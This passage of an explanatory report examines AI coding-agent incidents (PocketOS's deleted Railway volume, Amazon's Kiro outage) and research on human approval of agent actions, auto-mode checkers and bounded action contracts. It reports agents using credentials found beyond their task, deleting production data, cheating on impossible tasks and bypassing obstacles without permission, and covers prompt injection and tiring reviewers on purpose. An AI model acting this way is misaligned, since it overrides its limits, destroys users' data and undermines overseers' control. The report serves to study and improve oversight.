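3. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation on Railway's programming interface (API).
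4. It sent the API one request to delete a volume. The API did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data, which PocketOS's customers were using at the time. The backups disappeared with it.

Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which may be how the agent confused the two. Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer as it happened, and then began getting texts because systems were going down. He was a human on the loop, but he had no chance to step in because the agent took only nine seconds.

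On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days seems to have been spent reaching someone who could recover the data.

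### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway published its own account on the Tuesday. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) confirms Crane's account of the token, the single request and the lack of any delay, but differs from it in three places.

| Question | Crane, the day after | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, Railway also offered tokens for one workspace, project or environment, but did not make the choice obvious |
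| What happened to the backups? | They were on the deleted volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable on the dashboard, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite |
| Was the data lost? | Three months of it, as far as anyone could tell him | No, Railway recovered all of it |

Crane later confirmed the recovery, so Railway is right about the data. But he had good reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them all. He also could not have restored the data himself, and Railway's staff had to do it.

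Each is partly right about the token. Narrower tokens existed, but those Abdelwahab describes for scripts limit where a token works, not which operations it allows. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, Crane would have needed a token for the production environment, and the agent could have used that to delete the production volume too. To be safe, he needed a token that could only edit domains.

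### Why written rules did not stop the agent

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules for the project, and Cursor supplies its own. The agent later quoted a rule that forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a request to a cloud host.

A better-worded rule would have been of limited help, because a rule is text in the language model's input and only makes some actions less likely. Unless the tool around the model enforces the rule, nothing checks the agent's next action against it before the action happens. Railway's API received a valid token, but not the rule, and carried out the request.

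Instructions only partly restrained Claude Opus 4.6 in testing, according to its system card, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's tests. On programming tasks designed to be impossible, the model cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% of the time when told not to cheat and to report the problem instead. When working through a graphical interface, it often got round obstacles without permission, even when its instructions discouraged this.

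Anthropic had also seen behaviour much like the PocketOS agent's. An employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-hosting site, without giving it a login. The model searched the company's systems instead of asking for one, found a token it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. However, Opus 4.6 was more cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor in a set of realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes. A customer could not have predicted from these mixed results what the agent would do with a token it happened to find.

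Suppose a written rule cuts the chance of a wrongful deletion from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 4,000. A firm whose agents do 20,000 tasks a month should still expect five wrongful deletions a month. If the agents cannot reach any credential that can delete a volume, the firm should expect none, however many tasks they do.

Cursor also advertises software guardrails that can block dangerous commands regardless of the model's output. It is not clear why they failed here. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). The agent sent its request with curl, a general program for contacting web services. A filter that looks for known dangerous commands could easily miss a deletion inside an ordinary web request.

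### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this answer a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's explanation, like any post hoc explanation, does not establish the cause, because the model could have composed it from the text of the session alone. A full log would show whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, though no log could confirm that it "guessed". Crane's post reproduces only the command and the apology.

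Other agents have apologised in much the same way. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, another coding company, wiped a database during a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told its user, Lemkin, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called the episode a catastrophic failure on its part. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised. If an agent apologises after every deletion, the apology can't help an engineer distinguish between causes.

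In another case, a Claude Code agent used by the engineer Alexey Grigorev erased a live website and years of course data. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. An engineer can find and fix a fault like that, then check that the fix works.

PocketOS could investigate the cause of its outage by recreating the credential mismatch with dummy data and rerunning the agent many times, giving the two volumes different names in half the runs. If the agent tried to delete the production volume only when the names matched, the shared name was part of the cause, regardless of what the agent said about guessing.

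### Permission scope and reversibility

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API, and the customer can cancel it during that time. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the change and gave the incident as the reason. The dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, already had the same delay, but a program with a token could delete a volume immediately through the API. Abdelwahab says the API had no delay because automated deployment scripts had always relied on it to do exactly what they requested. That made sense while the scripts were fixed and an engineer had read them.

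The two-day delay would have made Crane's supervision useful, because he knew within minutes that something was wrong and could have cancelled the deletion himself. It would also reduce the need for prior approval. Singapore's framework recommends human approval for permanent deletions, but an agent could reasonably start a deletion without approval if the customer had two days to undo it.

The two-day delay on deleting volumes does not help if an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens for a week. It also does not affect commands that run inside the database. A Railway customer who had erased part of a database with one such command complained, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, that the publicity about PocketOS had led people to expect more protection than Railway gives. The delay is also a drawback for anyone who needs data deleted immediately.

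Limiting a credential's permissions works earlier, by making the action impossible. But somebody has to foresee what each credential will need, and one broad token is easier to create than five narrow ones. Railway promised only to reconsider how it presents the choice between them. It also has a feature called Guardrails that lets a team's administrators disable certain actions for other members, but at the time of the post it covered two network settings and could not have blocked the deletion.

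Railway would prefer agents to connect through a newer route, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab overstates when he writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent used the old route because it found a token that worked there, and any agent could do the same if someone leaves a powerful token within its reach.

A company needs both safeguards, because some agents must be able to delete things to do their work. It also needs a copy of its data that the agent cannot reach. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had kept a copy that the request did not destroy. A television production seems not to have recovered its work. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an agent with access to the production server wiped the finished season and that the show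 cannot air.

### Amazon and the Kiro tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let the agent change a system that customers use, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it the same permissions. The change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

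Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon said that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

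These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in both, the permissions were too broad. That explains how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted a running system to solve a smaller problem, but Amazon has not said that any engineer proposed it. If Kiro asks for approval before acting, someone either turned that setting off or approved the deletion, and Amazon does not say which. "User error" also leaves unclear who made the error, because the engineer who used the role may not be the person who configured it.

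Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This is consistent with the claim of simple user error, since a second reviewer is a standard remedy for human mistakes and would catch an agent's mistakes too. The Decoder, however, finds the two hard to reconcile. The Stack raises a better question about whether the rule applies when an agent, rather than an engineer, requests access. Amazon's statement does not address this.

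The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that both outages were small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. It said more specifically that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which does not rule out an internal problem.

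### Amazon's retail site in March 2026

A separate dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers could not access the checkout, their accounts or product prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers the dispute and Amazon's reply.

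Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say whether this was the six-hour outage, so outsiders cannot attribute that outage to AI. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But CNBC had obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

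If Amazon's description is right, neither narrower permissions for the agent nor a delayed delete would have prevented that incident, because the agent changed nothing. A person with the proper authority acted on bad advice, which looks like automation bias. Amazon could have prevented it by correcting or removing the old wiki page, or the engineer could have checked the advice against a current source. The six-hour outage, whatever its cause, locked shoppers out, and Amazon presumably lost sales.

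### Who could have prevented the losses, and who bore them

| | PocketOS | Kiro at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to ask before it uses a credential it happens to find | Train the model to ask before it deletes a running system |
| Tool maker | Cursor: block deletion requests that the user has not approved | Amazon: require confirmation for deletions, whatever the engineer's role allows |
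| Cloud host | Railway: delay API deletions, offer tokens for single operations | Amazon: give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer |
| Customer | PocketOS: keep a recent backup with another company | AWS customers: nothing |
| Engineer | Crane: keep the token where the agent could not read it | Check the role's permissions and ask a colleague to review the change |
| Who bore the loss | Rental firms, their customers and PocketOS | Cost Explorer users in the region, and Amazon |

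In the PocketOS case, an effective block in Cursor or any one of the measures in the lower three rows would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. Railway could have protected the most people with the least effort, because it had already built the delay for its dashboard and every customer with a token was exposed to the same risk. Crane could have protected only his own company, and to do that he had to know how much the token could do, which Railway had not made clear. He still bears some responsibility for keeping the only recent backups with the same host as the data.

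The rental firms lost a Saturday's records, though they had not chosen Cursor, the token or Railway. Cooper described the cause to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a token with full permissions, which puts most of the blame on PocketOS. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and said he had contacted lawyers. Whether a company can escape liability by blaming its software is a legal question that courts have examined more fully in cases involving cars.

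Amazon made the tool, hosted the service and employed the engineer, so it could have prevented the Kiro outage at several points. But in its statement, Amazon attributed the outage to one user's permissions. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits this fairly well, although Amazon changed its own procedures and did not name the engineer.

### Ordinary failures of change management?

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. On this view, these outages are ordinary failures of change management, the process by which an organisation proposes, reviews, tests and, if necessary, reverses changes to its live systems. Two much larger outages in November 2026 provide a comparison because nobody has linked either to AI.

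On 12 November, Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day. According to Roda's *When nobody checks the work*, an earlier network upgrade had introduced a fault that a later change exposed. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country. Its contractor, L3Harris, later found that two types of router were incompatible, and that replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse until messages flooded the network. The fault affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days before the outage, but officials did not connect the two.

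The FAA outage resembled PocketOS's in two ways. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones, so a single fault could disable both, much as one request removed PocketOS's database and every backup that Crane could see. Recovery also depended on a supplier, in this case L3Harris. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the ground stop could have ended sooner if L3Harris had located the problem faster, according to the Associated Press's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026).

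Engineers at Microsoft and L3Harris were making planned changes with hidden faults that a careful reviewer might well have missed. At PocketOS, nobody had planned to delete a volume. If the agent had asked Crane first, he would surely have refused, since deleting a disk is a drastic way to fix a login problem, even in a test system. So change management would probably have helped more at PocketOS than in either November outage, but the agent could skip it because it had a token that worked without anyone's approval.

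Amazon's argument is therefore stronger on the remedy than on the cause. Narrow permissions, a second reviewer and a way to undo mistakes protect a system from errors by engineers and agents alike. But agents may still make these mistakes more often than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but it gave no figures, and it sells Kiro. To settle the question, a company would have to compare the share of engineers' changes that cause outages with the share of agents' changes that do, on similar systems.

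Roda warns that AI tools may make changes faster than people can check them. Suppose agents make mistakes as often as people do but allow a company to make ten times as many changes. Its reviewers will have ten times as much to read, and unless they catch a larger share of the mistakes, the company will have ten times as many failures.

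## How well people approve a coding agent's actions

A request for approval would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but such a request only helps if someone reads it. Developers also approve fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

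Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they watch it and step in (human on the loop) instead of approving each action (human in the loop).

The interruptions are weak evidence that this kind of oversight prevents harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed. Anthropic accepts that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their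 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

### How Anthropic measured oversight

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

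Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations. In the researchers' checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 87% and 67% are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in the data, though customers may also review actions in ways that Anthropic cannot see. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real work from tests.

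The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and it may understate the risk because the researchers examined each call in isolation. An agent that reads a file containing a password has done nothing irreversible yet, but its next call might use that password to delete a database.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally do. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since an agent that keeps stopping for approval gets less done. The conclusion may still be right, but the data come from one company's models. The evidence on experienced users also comes almost entirely from programming, where people can test the result in a way that a lawyer cannot test a contract drafted by an agent.

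### What people do with a prompt

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

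An experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

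Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and auto mode stopped it after it chose a role with full administrative control.

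Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August.

The test probably exaggerates how badly people review commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, whereas a developer responsible for a company's live database would presumably take more care. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. The experiment did not measure how often auto mode blocks safe commands, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts that rate at about 0.4% in real use.

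In its figures from real use, which cover sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison has a weakness, because users chose which mode to work in and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Willison, who writes a blog about software, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when its latest models ran with no permission checks, so most of the protection came from the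 models themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also avoid repeated prompts by setting rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

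The 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which dealt with email, a calendar and an airport trip. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

The first group had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

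| | Approve every action | Model checks first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach that went ahead, with or without a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

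The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's check, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

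The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the required actions, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they did not know which requests were coming.

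The approval rates of 40%, 46% and 67% are not directly comparable. The first two groups saw a prompt for every overreach action, but people in the third group saw none for categories they had set to "never", so the 67% leaves out many of the strictest decisions. Counting those blocked actions as refusals, and actions under "allow" rules as approvals, lowers the third group's rate to 60%. The missing prompts therefore explain only part of why people who wrote rules appear more lenient.

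The experiment cannot explain the rest. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the group with the most prompts approved the least overreach, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

Overreach is not always harmful. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The setting was artificial, with no real money or data at stake. Yan recruited more people for the rules group after the random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

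Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. A company should not treat that feeling as evidence that its permission system works.

### Reports of damaged files

Review also fails in real incidents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, the agent had automatic approval, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. Six reports had both problems.

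The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed to 218. These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people post about a wiped drive but rarely about a prompt they read and rejected. They do show that review fails in more than one way. Someone who reads every prompt can still approve something harmful if the prompt shows only the command and not its effects.

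For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. In another case that Zhong and colleagues describe, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code containing several commands, along with an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. A user who chose that option to save time could have let the agent edit other files later without asking.

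Developers report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they would not read anything if a deadline were three hours away.

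The survey also gives some support to human review. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. If they do, a high approval rate could partly reflect sensible priorities, with people approving routine requests quickly and concentrating on the rest. But this works only when people can tell that a request is dangerous. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

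Developers have to check the agent's code as well as its actions. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether people who review the code carefully are as careful when the agent asks to do something. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its best code reviewers are also the best at deciding which actions to approve.

### Attention as a limited budget

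A person has only so much attention to spend on approvals in a day, and each harmless prompt uses some of it. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a day, one of which is harmful. One company makes an employee approve all 300. Another uses software to pick the five riskiest and asks the employee only about those. The chance of catching the harmful action is:

Chance that the employee sees it × chance that the employee refuses it

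Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple formula for a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every harmful action in the first C prompts. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. At prompt number n, it is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, half of the harmful actions at the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. If the harmful action is equally likely to be any of the 300, the first company's chance of catching it is the average over all the prompts. The first 25 contribute 25, the next 40 contribute 23.6, and the last 235 contribute 47:

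(25 + 23.6 + 47) / 300 ≈ 0.32

At the second company, the employee is still fresh at the fifth prompt, so catching the harmful action depends on whether the software includes it among its five choices. If the software does so 80% of the time, the company has an 80% chance of catching the action. Asking five times is safer than asking 300 times as long as the software includes the harmful action more than 32% of the time. If it chose five actions at random, it would include the harmful one less than 2% of the time, and asking about every action would be safer.

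Anthropic's testers did much worse than this imaginary reviewer. Suppose the employee catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did. The first company then has a 7% chance of catching the harmful action, and the second has about a 14% chance. Asking less often doubles the chance of catching it, but it still usually gets through because even a fresh reviewer often fails to recognise it.

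The best number of prompts also depends on how well the software identifies risk. Turan's simulation used 125 coding actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and a fairly weak model to sort them. With C at 25, the reviewer still had to judge 64% of the actions under the safest setting, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer had to judge every action. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little.

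An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When an attacker placed 50 harmless actions before a malicious one, the reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. A system that referred 26% of routine actions resisted until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

### Asking less often

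A company can safely remove an approval prompt if the agent cannot do serious damage without it. One method is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Another is to make the action reversible, as Railway did when it delayed deletions.

Zhong and colleagues apply the second idea to files. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or rejects them in a final review. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the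 user less.

YoloFS still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password. It delays only changes to files on the user's computer, so it would not have delayed the PocketOS deletion, which the agent requested from a cloud host.

Some systems try to reduce approval prompts by learning from a user's earlier choices. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only mean that the user was tired or in a hurry. If someone clicks "allow" 40 times without reading, a system that learns from those clicks will grant permanent permission for actions the user never considered.

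Refusals can be ambiguous too. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

### Prompts that show consequences

The few prompts that remain should give the user enough information to decide. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent reads a supplier's note with hidden instructions, copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the prompt also shows where the data came from.

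*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four kinds of prompt. Each of 80 volunteers saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
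| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Users had to compare this with the original instruction themselves.

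Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each prompt. The participants also had more reason to be alert than most employees, since half the requests they saw were harmful.

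These prompts take about twice as long to answer as ones with a short description. At 33 seconds each, 300 would take about two and three-quarter hours, while five would take less than three minutes. So informative prompts are practical only if a company also reduces the number of prompts.

The software must also identify the consequence correctly. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. If it misses one, the reviewer may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

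Prompts could also offer more choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys existing systems, some of which let users attach comments or edit an action before approving it. In the invoice case, the user could then remove the raw rows and let the agent send the totals instead of refusing the whole request.

### Separate reviewers

The person approving an agent's actions is usually the person who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends giving the reviewing job to someone who does not benefit from approval and whose employer does not judge them on output. It also recommends that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI so that they keep the skills to judge it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi base these proposals on research into automation and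 have not tested them on agents.

A separate reviewer has less reason to hurry, but also knows less about the task. The developer who asked for a clean-up knows which files are disposable, while a colleague might have to ask. A second reviewer also gets tired. If two fresh reviewers each catch 17% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 31%. If each catches only 5%, together they catch about 10%. But they would probably miss many of the same commands, because they would read the same unclear prompts.

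A model makes a better first reviewer for routine commands because it does not get tired. Adding a person to check everything it allows may achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers caught six of them. A company would probably get more from a separate human reviewer who checks only a few actions with serious consequences, such as changes to a live database, and has time to investigate them.

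The company can test its reviewers by planting requests that they ought to refuse, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. It must ensure that approving a planted request has no effect. Mitchell and colleagues would give reviewers who miss these tests a break, a change of task or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expect to be judged this way may refuse harmless requests to protect their scores, so the company should also track how many legitimate actions they block.

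## An enterprise system that limits agents to predefined actions

A company that cannot rely on reviewers to catch bad actions can instead decide in advance which actions an agent may take. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes such a system in deployed software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. A language model works out what the user wants and proposes an action from a fixed list, but the business software carries it out. In the developers' own test, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With its main checks switched off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice.

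### What an action contract contains

Each item on the list is a typed action contract, a piece of code that defines one thing the agent may do, such as creating a client. "Typed" means that the contract fixes what kind of value each input must be, for example a number or a date. A contract contains:

- a name and description
- the inputs that the action needs
- a permission test, such as whether this user may create clients
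- a validation function that applies the business's rules to the inputs
- the function that performs the action
- wording for reporting success or failure to the user

The model receives each action's description and required inputs, but the code that tests and performs the action stays in the business software. The tests reuse the rules that already apply when employees fill in forms, so engineers don't have to maintain a second set. An administrator must publish a new action before the model can use it, and can restore an earlier version of the action list.

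A tool can change after a company approves it. For example, a function that updates invoices might later also email customers. *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes contracts that specify each tool's approved version and side effects, so that software can reject a request that no longer matches its tool's contract.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of a design agency types "Change John's March invoice to £450". A contract for changing invoices, built like Sohail and Haider's contract for updating clients, would handle the request as follows.

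1. The software works out which actions this employee may take and offers the model only those.
2. The model chooses "change invoice" and fills in the client, the month and the amount.
3. The system tests the employee's permission again, looks for missing inputs and applies the business's rules to the amount.
4. It searches for the client. If several match, it asks the employee to choose.
5. If the company has classed the action as sensitive, the employee sees the planned change and can confirm or cancel it.
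6. The business software changes the invoice with the same code it uses when an employee edits one by hand. That code checks the employee's authority once more, and confirms that the invoice belongs to a workspace the employee may use.

| Mistake | Where it stops | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The employee may not edit invoices | Step 1 | The model replies that it cannot do this |
| Three clients are called John | Step 4 | The employee picks one |
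| The amount is −£450 | Step 3 | The system names the faulty input, and the model asks for another |
| The invoice belongs to another workspace | Step 6 | The server refuses the change |
| The amount is £540 | Nowhere automatically | The employee may notice it in step 5 |

The business software carries out the change because the model could otherwise skip the checks, as PocketOS's agent did. The model has no access to the database, so it can only propose a plan, and the software can refuse a bad one. The company's existing rules also apply to the agent without anyone having to copy them.

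### The test

Sohail and Haider tested a copy of the system with six contracts and invented data that included three clients named John. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They designed most of the 25 tasks to provoke a particular failure. They ran each task twice, once with every check on and once with the permission filter, the validation and the request for confirmation switched off. The list of actions and the business software's own checks stayed in place both times.

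| | All checks on | Three checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Ambiguous names | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Several steps | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
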